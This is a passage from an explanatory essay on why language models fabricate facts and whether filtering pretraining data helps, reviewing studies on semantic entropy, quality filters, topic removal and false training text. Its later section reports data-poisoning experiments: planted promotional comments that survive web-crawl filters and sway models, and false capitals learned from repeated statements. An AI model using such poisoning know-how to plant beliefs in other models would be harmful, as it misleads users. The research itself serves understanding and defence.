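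If a calibrated base model faces many questions on which its top answer has a probability of 18%, greedy decoding will be right on about 18% of them and fabricate on the other 82%. If the probabilities of the other 49 answers are calibrated too, plain sampling will be right about 5% of the time. (This is the sum of the squared probabilities, because each answer is as likely to be true as it is to be drawn.) Greedy decoding therefore reduces the errors from 95 in 100 to 82. Most of the errors come from the flat distribution rather than the random draw, so the third premise is wrong about the cause of such errors but close to right about where they arise.

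### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

If a fabrication comes from a flat distribution, sampling again should usually produce a different one. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built a detector on this idea. They call wrong answers that vary in this way "confabulations". When asked for the function of the protein STARD10, one model gave a different wrong function each time.

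Their method samples ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Semantic entropy then measures the spread over the groups, where p is the probability of a group:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

The Ruritania model scores 0.9 before filtering and 3.7 after the blunt filter, using natural logarithms. A score of zero would mean that every answer had the same meaning.

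Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 0.5. Measuring the spread over exact wordings instead of meanings gave 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that confabulations are a main kind of error, at least in the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models used for that average. This is good evidence for the third premise, though a score of 0.79 leaves many errors undetected. The detector would also flag Strelsau, which is right but comes from a flat distribution.

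It works much less well on learned falsehoods, because models repeat them consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The third premise is not meant to cover these errors.

Some fabrications probably repeat as well. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that models got wrong under greedy decoding and drew 15 more answers to each at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on the rest. Some of that gap results from choosing the first group for its agreement.

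Their comparison of model sizes casts more doubt on the premise. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A flat distribution may therefore explain a smaller share of errors in larger models.

Widespread false text seems unlikely to explain all the self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. A popular myth should have misled both models more often, though the Llama model is larger and presumably knows more. Overshadowing could also make a model repeat an error, as when it names Rome every time someone asks about the capital of Arno. A model can also give the same answer in all 15 samples without being nearly certain of it. If a wrong answer has a probability of 80% and a single rival has the other 20%,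 sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the 80% to 94%, and all 15 samples will give the wrong answer about 40% of the time.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty on questions it can answer correctly. They counted a model as able to answer a question if all six of its answers were correct, one greedy and five sampled. Then they changed the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be accurate. The models now got between 3% and 14% of these questions wrong, depending on the model, prompt and question set. When asked for truthful answers, one Llama model changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

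They then measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy and the probability of the answer's first token, and set the threshold for certainty where it best separated right from wrong answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts counted as certain. Neither missing text nor a flat distribution explains these errors, because the model had just answered the same question correctly six times.

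Later training seems to make models more confident in their hallucinations. In the base version of Mistral, about a fifth of the hallucinations that Simhi and colleagues studied began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about a fifth began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.9. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that preference training left a Mistral model overconfident, while fine-tuning on example answers did much less harm.

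Reasoning before answering may make a model's wrong answers even more likely to match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested Qwen3 models, in which written reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on. For the larger model, the chance of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems. The tests used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether the same happens with names and dates.

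### A mountain with two heights

*Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* gives an example of a wrong answer with a moderate probability. A 2016 survey put Mount Bartle Frere in Australia at 1,611 metres, but some government websites still give the older figure of 1,622. After the opening "1,", GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave "611" a probability of 75.29% and "622" a probability of 23.68%. The next candidate, "613", had 0.13%.

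The model had learned both figures from conflicting pages, and almost no other answer competed with them, so its outdated answer is a learned falsehood. Deleting the outdated pages should make that answer rarer, but deleting old and new pages at the same rate would leave the balance between the two figures roughly unchanged.

The later GPT-4o assigned the correct height a probability of 99.3%, and 494 of 500 sampled answers were right. But when the prompt first mentioned a bank balance of $1,622, the probability of the outdated height rose to 67.9%. Greedy decoding would then give the wrong height every time, so whether it prevents this error depends on the prompt.

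### Why the sentence sounds certain

An answer appears in the same plain sentence whether the model gave it a high or low probability, because most of the words in the sentence do not depend on the fact. A model can easily predict the form "The capital of Ruritania is" from thousands of sentences about other countries, and only the name is in doubt. The people who wrote those sentences generally knew the capital, or thought they did, so they had no reason to hedge. A model that imitates them will be uncertain about which city to name but will still write an assertion. Once the decoder has picked Zenda, the model continues as if that name had been in the text from the start.

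For the same reason, an average over a whole answer is not very informative. Suppose 19 tokens of a 20-token sentence have a probability of 97% each and the name has 1.7%. The geometric mean, the usual average for probabilities that multiply, is still 79%. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found means of about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for incorrect ones in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The five fabrications with the highest means reached about 0.95. Refusals scored high too, since a stock apology is easy to predict. These averages mostly reflect how predictable the wording is, so they are weak evidence against the third premise. To test the premise, researchers have to measure the probability of the answer itself, as the studies that group answers by meaning do.

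Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* describes fabrications as best guesses from a system whose training rewarded guessing. A model could still decline to answer if it had an internal signal that the fact was missing.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal, at least for names. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components called features, many of which respond to something a person can describe. One feature responded mainly to known names, such as LeBron James or the film *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to unknown ones, such as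 an invented player called Wilson Brown or a film called *20 Angry Men*.

The features affect whether the model answers. Strengthening the one for unknown names made the smallest model decline almost every question, even one about a famous player. Strengthening the one for known names made it invent details about Wilson Brown. The researchers found both features in the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline, so later training seems to build on a signal that pretraining creates. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* summarises a similar finding about Claude, which declines unfamiliar questions by default unless circuits for known names override the refusal, sometimes wrongly.

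If recognising a name prompts a model to answer, removing some of the text about a person may cause more fabrication than removing all of it. Suppose a filter removes every page about a minor chess player. The model may fail to recognise his name and decline to give his birth date. If the filter removes his biography but leaves the tournament tables that list him, the model may recognise his name and invent the date. These experiments did not vary the training corpus, so this is only a prediction.

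Kazei tested a related case with 784 questions. Of these, 153 concerned obscure facts that the training data probably contained, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B got about two thirds of them wrong and declined none. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. The model therefore seems to have declined because of a cue in the question rather than because it lacked the fact. This supports the fourth premise well for a small model and poorly learned facts.

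But developers can change this behaviour without changing the corpus. Kazei shifted the model's internal state just before it began to answer. Most of the fabrications then opened as refusals, though only about a third became complete refusals. The opposite shift turned most refusals into fabrications but left correct answers intact, so the choice to answer is at least partly separate from the knowledge. Llama 3's developers trained the model to refuse, by generating refusals to questions it had answered confidently and wrongly.

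Researchers disagree about whether fabrication has its own internal signature. *HalluSAE* (2026) links particular features to particular errors, such as a swapped number or name. Kazei found no single feature for fabrication in Qwen3-1.7B, and suggests that the model tries to answer by default and fabricates when it lacks the fact.

### Noisy text and the unreliable tail

An older argument reaches the opposite conclusion about filtering, that noisy text puts probability into the tail and removing the noise takes it out. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020), Kang and Hashimoto blamed hallucination on log loss, the standard training penalty described earlier. The penalty would be infinite if a model gave any training text a probability of zero, so the model has to reserve some probability for everything in the corpus, including nonsense.

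Suppose 2% of the sentences of some type end in nonsense. A model that assigns nonsense a 2% probability has an average loss of about 0.10. A model that assigns it a probability of one in a million has almost no loss on the other 98% of sentences, but its average loss is about 0.28. Training therefore favours the model that sometimes produces nonsense.

Kang and Hashimoto checked 300 news headlines used to train headline-writing models and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article, such as "Thursday" for an undated event. These headlines had an average penalty of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. A model can lower that penalty only by learning to add such details, and it will then add them where they are false. Their remedy, loss truncation, drops the examples with the highest penalties during training. People rated the resulting headlines as more accurate than those from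 the standard methods, and about as accurate as the human-written ones.

This mechanism can operate alongside the one in the Ruritania example, where the tail comes from gaps in what the model learned. Removing noise should shrink the tail this mechanism produces, but removing true pages along with the noise can enlarge the tail that comes from those gaps.

The headline experiment is also a poor guide to filtering web text. A headline is based on an article, so a surprising detail in the headline is probably unsupported. In pretraining, nothing in the preceding text supports an isolated fact, so a true birth date can be as surprising as a false one. Dropping high-penalty text could therefore delete rare facts along with the noise. Kang and Hashimoto also trained on all the data before they dropped anything. They found that penalties early in training don't reliably identify faulty examples,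 and that a model can learn to write fluently even from them. These results support removing noise late in training more than filtering it out beforehand.

Later work is more favourable to log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues argue, much as Kalai and colleagues do, that it also pushes base models towards calibration. On this view, the probability in the tail is partly a useful measure of the model's uncertainty, which other software can estimate by sampling several answers.

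*Entropy Regularization* (2026) also changes the penalty itself, adding a term that grows as predictions spread out. It applies this to verified example solutions, where a model needs to reserve less probability for mistakes. Sampling from a model trained this way is like sampling at a lower temperature, so the tests include greedy decoding to check whether the model is better or only sharper. On unverified web text, the same term could make a model give its errors more probability.

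## Models trained on filtered and unfiltered text compared

The most direct test of the argument would be to train the same model on filtered and on unfiltered text and count each version's false answers. Researchers have often trained such pairs, but they have usually measured how well the models predict text or answer multiple-choice questions, and have rarely counted false answers. These measurements can show whether filtering removes useful associations, but they are weaker evidence about hallucination, because a model can improve on both and still give more false answers.

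### Two early experiments

The developers of GPT-3 discarded about 98.7% of their Common Crawl text with a simple quality filter. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested whether such a filter can be too strict. Gao's filter was a classifier that favoured pages resembling OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It discarded 41% of documents at its mildest setting and 93% at its strictest. Gao filtered enough raw text at each setting to leave 40 gigabytes, then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each set.

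Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose at first as the filter got stricter, and then fell. On almost every task, a less filtered model did better than the most heavily filtered one. Gao argues that the classifier's score is only a proxy for quality, so a mild filter removes obvious rubbish, but a strict one selects text for whatever superficial features raise the score. To check this, Gao used another classifier to estimate how much of each training set resembled books. That share stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, and then dropped sharply. The share resembling abstracts of medical papers began to drop even earlier.

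This supports the first premise, since books and medical abstracts are not rubbish. But Gao did not measure how often the models made things up, and some of the 13 tasks, such as answering questions about a medical abstract, give the model the text it needs to answer.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found more benefit from filtering. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, using a quality classifier that Google had developed for earlier models. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and compared its scores with those of a model pretrained on all of C4. The table gives the change in percent, by the source of the questions:

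| Text kept | Wikipedia | Web | Books | Biomedical | Academic | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| best 91% | +1.2 | +0.7 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +2.5 |
| best 84% | −1.2 | +1.0 | −4.0 | +3.7 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| best 73% | −0.3 | +0.8 | −3.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| best 46% | −1.2 | +0.8 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| worst 73% | −5.0 | −4.5 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | −3.1 |

"Best" and "worst" refer only to the classifier's scores. The last column also covers two groups not shown, common-sense questions and questions altered slightly to make models fail. Results on both improved at every setting that kept the best text.

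The mildest filter improved results for every group except books. With stricter filters, the average gain shrank, the loss on books grew, and results on Wikipedia questions fell slightly below the unfiltered model's. The figures vary a little, so a change of about one percent may be noise. Deleting the lowest-scoring 27% of the text barely affected results on Wikipedia questions, but deleting the highest-scoring 27% lowered them by 5.0%. The loss therefore depends heavily on which text developers delete, not just how much.

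Longpre and colleagues also trained models on the Pile with one source removed at a time. Removing the Common Crawl pages, 27% of the corpus, lowered scores on academic questions by 5.9%, but removing the academic papers raised them by 2.2%. The researchers suspect that web pages and books cover academic subjects well enough to make up for the missing papers. Removing PubMed, a collection of medical papers, lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, so the other sources didn't fully make up for that loss.

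These scores are a rough measure of the models' factual knowledge, because one of the two question collections tests reading comprehension. Each of its questions comes with a passage that contains the answer, so a model could be missing many facts and still score well.

### One unfiltered pool, five filters

Mohri and colleagues tested which text produces the best model when compute is unlimited. They trained models of different sizes on their sample of about 670 million Common Crawl tokens (the pool) and on each of the five filtered versions described earlier. They trained for many passes over the same text and compared the lowest losses, measured on C4, on web pages selected for educational value and on synthetic textbook-like text. All three are fairly clean, so if anything this test favours the filters.

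The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered pool than on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the pool. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the pool than on any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner. A model with a billion parameters trained on the pool had the lowest loss of all, 3.37. Results on three sets of easy benchmark questions were roughly the same, though noisier.

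The DCLM-Baseline filter reduced the pool to about 14 million tokens, which is very little for a large model, so Mohri and colleagues repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text. The unfiltered pool still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

They suggest that a large model can keep junk apart from useful text, while a small one lacks the capacity. They prove this for a much simpler model, which has a fixed number of slots and can learn one kind of text in each. For example, if ignoring common facts adds 9 to the model's error, ignoring junk adds 4, and ignoring rare facts adds 1, a model with two slots does best by learning the common facts and the junk, so it gets the rare facts wrong. Deleting the junk frees a slot for them. A model with three slots learns everything and gains nothing from the deletion. This agrees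 with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that junk can keep a small model from storing useful facts.

The drawback of unfiltered text is the amount of training it needs. With a billion parameters, the model trained on the unfiltered pool overtook the one trained on the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. With 80 million parameters and the largest pool, the model trained on unfiltered text never overtook the other.

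The version of Common Crawl that Mohri and colleagues used is far larger still, at 240 trillion tokens. They estimate that training on all of it would beat training on the RefinedWeb version only once training used around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one two-thousandth of that amount, and cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

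They reached the estimate in two ways, by fixing the number of training tokens per parameter at 600 and by fixing the number of passes at four. Under the usual rule of six training operations per parameter per token, the first method implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained for roughly 40 passes over the whole crawl. The second implies about 170 trillion parameters. Both are long extrapolations, because the largest pool in the experiments was 24,000 times smaller than the crawl.

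Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that the results favour filtering for developers with today's budgets. When computing power is limited, a model trained on filtered text gives the right next token a higher probability on average than one trained on unfiltered text, which contradicts the second premise. The results support the premise only when a model is large relative to its corpus and has been trained on it many times.

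### Why scrambled pages helped

Mohri and colleagues also tried making the pool worse. In one test they added random strings made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. In another they added the scrambled pages mentioned earlier, which came from outside the pool and contained up to eight times as much text as the pool.

The scrambled pages made the smallest model worse. For the model with 330 million parameters, every mixture except the eightfold one outperformed the plain pool after about 11 billion tokens of training, and the researchers expected the eightfold mixture to do so eventually. Larger models trained with random strings mostly came close to matching those trained on the plain pool.

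A scrambled page keeps related words, such as France and Paris, together. After a few dozen words, a large model can infer that the page is scrambled and roughly what it is about, so it can raise the probability of other words on that subject. The same associations help it predict ordinary pages about France. They can't help with the first token, because no earlier words indicate whether the page is scrambled, and a mixture with twice as much scrambled text as pool lost its advantage there.

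This is the best evidence that very poor text can teach a model useful associations, but learning an association is not the same as learning a fact. Scrambling the words of "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" keeps "Sydney", "capital" and "Australia" together, but "not" no longer negates the claim. Mohri and colleagues also expect that a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn it.

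Some of the unfiltered pool's advantage could come from its size rather than from associations or anything else in its extra pages. A model that reads a small corpus dozens of times begins to memorise its wording, and almost any extra text can slow this down. Adding a small amount of the random strings seemed to improve results, even though they carry no information about the world. Mohri and colleagues think the strings might have helped by slowing memorisation or because they slightly resemble natural text in word length and spacing.

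The researchers also note that they did not fine-tune the models, so the experiments can't show how a chatbot built from one would behave. The pool probably had few duplicates, and it predates 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text. On factual accuracy, they offer only the brief check of pages matching exam questions.

### Better scores, worse predictions

A quality filter can raise a model's exam scores while making it worse at predicting the text that the filter treats as good. *The data-quality illusion*, later renamed *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, reports this result. The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on pages from a huge web collection, without repeating any text. They used several reference sets of good text and kept smaller and smaller shares of the pages, choosing those that scored highest.

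As the filter got stricter, the models generally answered more questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. They also got better at predicting the reference set at first, but then got worse, even though the filter picks pages that resemble that set. For two of the reference sets, the models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

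The reason lies in what the classifier learns. It has to tell the reference set from ordinary web text, so its score for a page rises with a ratio:

probability of the page in the reference set / probability of the page in ordinary web text

Suppose short factual notes make up 30% of both the reference set and the web, while exam-style explanations make up 5% of the reference set and 0.5% of the web. The ratio of reference share to web share is 1 for the notes and 10 for the explanations. A strict filter keeps the explanations and deletes the notes, even though the notes are six times as common in the reference set.

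The researchers then split one reference set into ten parts by score. As the filter got stricter, the models kept getting better at predicting the highest-scoring part but became much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part. The high-scoring text also resembled the benchmark more closely, which explains the rising test scores. The researchers conclude that this kind of filter is only "a way to better align with downstream evaluations".

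This result shows how a filter could cause the damage the argument describes without lowering any test score. If plain statements of obscure facts look like ordinary web text, a strict filter deletes them, and a school science test would not reveal the loss. The researchers, however, think that reference text resembling the web is probably of lower quality, though they did not check how many facts it contained.

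Their result is compatible with that of Mohri and colleagues. Developers can filter strictly if enough text remains to train the model without repetition, but if the filtered set is so small that the model must train on it many times, a larger, less filtered set may work better.

In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) grouped pages by meaning, had a language model rate a sample from each group, and kept the groups with high ratings. They trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. Models trained on the filtered text scored significantly better across eight benchmarks than models trained on a random sample of the same size. All eight are multiple-choice tests of common sense, science or general knowledge, and none measures how often a model hallucinates.

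### Loss, accuracy and false answers

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens don't state a fact. Suppose that 2% of the tokens in a test text are names, dates and numbers that a model can predict only if it knows them. Suppose also that filtering the training data lowers the loss by 0.02 on each of the other tokens, because the model has learned to write better, but raises it by 0.5 on the factual ones. The average loss falls by about 0.01, so the model looks slightly better, even though the typical probability it gives to a correct name, date or number has dropped by about 40%. The reverse is just as possible, so the unfiltered models' lower loss doesn't prove that they knew more facts.

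Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is closer to what matters, but the test supplies the possible answers, so a model can neither invent one nor abstain. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

A model with an accuracy of 40% has therefore learned only 20% of the answers. If a user asks the same questions without the options, and the model always answers, about 80% of its answers will be false. If it abstains whenever it hasn't learned the answer, none will be false. If a better corpus raises its accuracy to 46%, it will have learned 28% of the answers, and about 72% of its answers will be false if it still answers every question. So higher accuracy should reduce hallucination on the subjects a benchmark covers, as long as the model is no more likely than before to guess when it hasn't learned the answer,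 but it is poor evidence about subjects the benchmark leaves out.

A model can guess better than chance on a multiple-choice test by using cues in the options. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on a four-option biology test, where random guessing would average 25%. The researchers had to remove the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

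### Deleting a whole topic

Experiments that filter out true text about a dangerous subject come closest to showing what a model does when its training data lacks the sources for an answer.

*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The stronger of its two filters, a blocklist of terms linked to dangerous biology, removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. This filter had little effect on scores in 53 subjects unrelated to biology or on tests of reading comprehension and common sense.

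One test on the removed topic compared the probabilities that the model gave to each answer without seeing the other options. The filtered models scored no better than chance. The second premise clearly holds here, because the right answer had become no more probable than the wrong ones. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so they lacked only the facts, not the ability to use them. However, the researchers didn't train the models to follow instructions or hold conversations, and didn't measure whether they would invent an answer or abstain.

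Filtering had a milder effect in an Anthropic study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and replaced it with documents from a larger collection, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on equal numbers of documents. Accuracy on questions about the removed topic fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. By the formula above, the share of answers the model knew fell from about 12% to 8%. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. If the filter was too strict, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the removed topic. Again, the researchers tested only multiple-choice accuracy and prediction, so the study did not measure how often the models invented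 answers.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes the only experiment in this group in which models answered in their own words. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on three filtered versions of educational web text. In the first, they deleted whole documents about medicine. In the second, they left medical words in place but did not train the model to predict them. In the third, they also replaced those words with a marker.

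Filtering by token was more precise than filtering by document. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of their tokens were medical, so deleting those documents removes about as much other text as medical text. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on the humanities and on science outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores.

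The researchers then trained the largest models as chatbots and asked them common health questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. The token-filtered models' replies were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and much less coherent and relevant. Document filtering had a smaller effect. Some replies repeated a word endlessly or were unrelated to the question, but others were fluent and false.

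None of the four models abstained on a question about how adults usually get botulism, a rare form of poisoning. The unfiltered model gave the correct answer, food contaminated with a particular bacterium. The model trained without medical documents also gave food as the source, but listed salmonella and other wrong causes. The model not trained to predict medical words gave the causes as "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media". The model with the marker described botulism as a kind of cell division.

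These answers support the argument more directly than any other result from a filtering experiment. Removing true text led to confident fabrications, as the fourth premise predicts. The answer about salmonella is the most worrying because a reader might believe it. The document filter had left enough text for the model to connect botulism with food, but apparently not enough for it to get the cause right. If this is typical, a filter that removes part of a subject may lead to more believable fabrications than one that removes nearly all of it. This is only one question, though, and the model answered others better. For example, when asked whether lung cancer can be cured, it gave chemotherapy, radiation and surgery as treatments.

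The experiment also differs greatly from ordinary filtering. Its filter removed all the text it could find on a whole field, whereas a quality filter usually leaves many pages about any common disease. The chatbot training consisted of general conversations, which probably included few examples of admitting ignorance. Further training on example refusals did make the models decline medical questions. The models were small, and even the one trained on unfiltered text was weak at medicine by current standards.

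### Nobody has tested a truth filter on a pretraining corpus

None of these filters deleted text because it was false. Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they removed false text from a pretraining corpus, trained a model on the rest and measured how often it hallucinated. The standard view implies, plausibly, that such a model would make fewer false statements.

The closest test on language models concerns fine-tuning. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) collected documents about particular people or things, some written by humans and some by a model. It removed claims that a filter judged incorrect, joined the remaining claims into a new training set, fine-tuned models on it and measured how often they hallucinated. Its subtitle, "Models' Internal Beliefs Can Improve Factuality", suggests that a model's own beliefs may be the best guide to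 which claims to keep. The result does not transfer easily to pretraining, because a model has already learned most of its facts by the time of fine-tuning, so deleting a claim then need not remove the model's only source for it.

*OVFact* (2025) describes a filter that removes image captions mentioning things that aren't in the picture. The researchers trained one model on a full set of captions and another on a filtered set a fifth of the size. In the examples they examined, the model trained on the filtered set described new pictures more accurately and left out no more detail.

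Captions are an unusually easy case for filtering. The filter can compare each caption with its picture, but a web page about a minor chess player has no such reference. The model's input also includes the new picture when it writes a caption, so it doesn't need to remember the deleted examples. A chatbot that answers from memory depends on what its training text contained, and deleting four fifths of that text could remove many facts it needs.

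A truth filter for web pages would probably have to rely on a language model's judgement. Chen and colleagues tried several classifiers for harmful text, and a large model following written instructions was the best at recognising it in a set of artificial documents. But when they added this classifier to their filter for the real corpus, the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the harmful topic instead of lower. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones. A truth filter could likewise look accurate on test documents and fail on the web.

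In a very small experiment, *SynthSentry* (2026) mixed text containing eight invented facts with machine-generated or otherwise artificial text, which made up 70% of the total. It fine-tuned a model on the mixture after deleting a growing share of it, starting with the pieces its detector rated most suspicious. With nothing deleted, the model already recalled all eight facts in one version of the test and seven in the other. Recall stayed at that level until 60% of the text was deleted. It fell once deletions exceeded 70% and began to remove the text containing the facts.

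The researchers had expected the deletions to improve recall, but the artificial text had never impaired it. The experiment used only eight facts and 40 training steps, so it can't show how common either outcome is in a real corpus. The artificial text also didn't test whether a truth filter stops a model from learning false answers, which is the main benefit claimed for such a filter.

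## What a model learns from false text

Several teams have run the missing test of a truth filter in reverse, by adding false or slanted text to a model's training data and comparing the result with a model trained without it. The difference is roughly the harm that a perfect truth filter would prevent. The argument's fifth premise is that this harm is smaller than the harm filtering does. Whether that is true depends on how much a model learns from realistic amounts of false text, and on whether training on such text also helps the model.

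### Planted comments

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained models on web text mixed with short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. One exchange claims that rural drivers consistently prefer Citroën, which is the kind of thing a spammer might post under a news article. The researchers wrote 60 exchanges for each of three pairs of companies, put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They then checked which company's name a model found more likely in otherwise identical answers. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score for the favoured company, before and after fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples:

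| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before | 0.001% planted, after | 0.1% planted, before | 0.1% planted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the lowest setting, planted text made up 0.001% of the training text and moved the largest base model by 11 points. That percentage understates how much planted text the models were trained on. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens and the smallest on about 26,000. If an exchange takes 50 tokens, each of the 40 exchanges appeared about 260 times in the largest model's training text and about 13 times in the smallest's. This difference in repetition may be why the effect at this setting grows with model size.

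Fine-tuning hid most of the effect in the larger models. The remaining two or three points are based on 60 test exchanges and could be noise. However, these results concern brand preferences, and a model may retain a definite claim, such as a date, more strongly.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how often a planted comment would get through a real pipeline. They took archived pages with comment sections, swapped in their own comments, and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those pages survived the filters:

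0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about one crawled page in 750, which is twice the share of Olmo 3's documents that come from Wikipedia.

The filters removed pages with planted text only slightly more often than pages with their original comments, 7.2% of which survived. Deduplication made no difference. A quality filter scores a page as a whole, so a false comment can survive because the article above it is well written. The pipeline deleted more than nine in ten of these pages, many because they weren't in English. What the comments claimed had little effect, so ordinary filtering is an inefficient way to remove falsehoods.

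### False capitals

A model can learn a specific false fact almost completely if its training text states it often enough. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, continued the training of eight released models on text that included 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained a copy of each model on the same text with the true capitals. Then they gave the models sentence openings like those in the false statements and compared the probabilities of the two cities. The models trained on false statements gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

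The researchers also tested whether the false fact affected decisions, using a guessing game. Its board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The rule can absorb one wrong answer. In the last two columns below, the first figure is for training on true statements and the second for training on false ones:

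| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Game ends on false capital | Game ends on true capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

So a model can prefer Berlin at the end of a familiar sentence and still answer most other questions about France as if the capital were Paris. Xiao Zhang found that fine-tuned models tend to learn which words occur together. That would explain the difference, since the direct test closely matches the planted sentences and the game does not.

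Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it ended on the false capital only 10.3 points more often. Most of its new errors were therefore cities that no planted statement had given as that country's capital. This can happen when some of the seven answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, and together they point to a third city. So false text can cause errors that resemble fabrications, as well as learned falsehoods.

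Training on true text can undo some of the damage, depending on whether the false statements replaced true ones or appeared beside them. In one follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu took models for which false statements had replaced the true ones and trained them on the true statements until they preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time when asked directly. The game still ended on the true capital in only 10.8% of cases, below the 12.5% expected by chance. The figure was 88.4% for models that had the same extra training but had never seen the false statements. In another follow-up, the false statements had appeared beside true ones. After correction, these models ended the game on the true capital in 82.7% of cases, scoring sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the clean models.

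Web text about capitals is more like the second case, because true pages greatly outnumber false ones. An obscure fact whose only page is wrong is more like the first. Further training on unrelated text didn't help. In one test, the number of prompts that the model answered with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The brand preferences, by contrast, largely faded in bigger models after fine-tuning on unrelated text.

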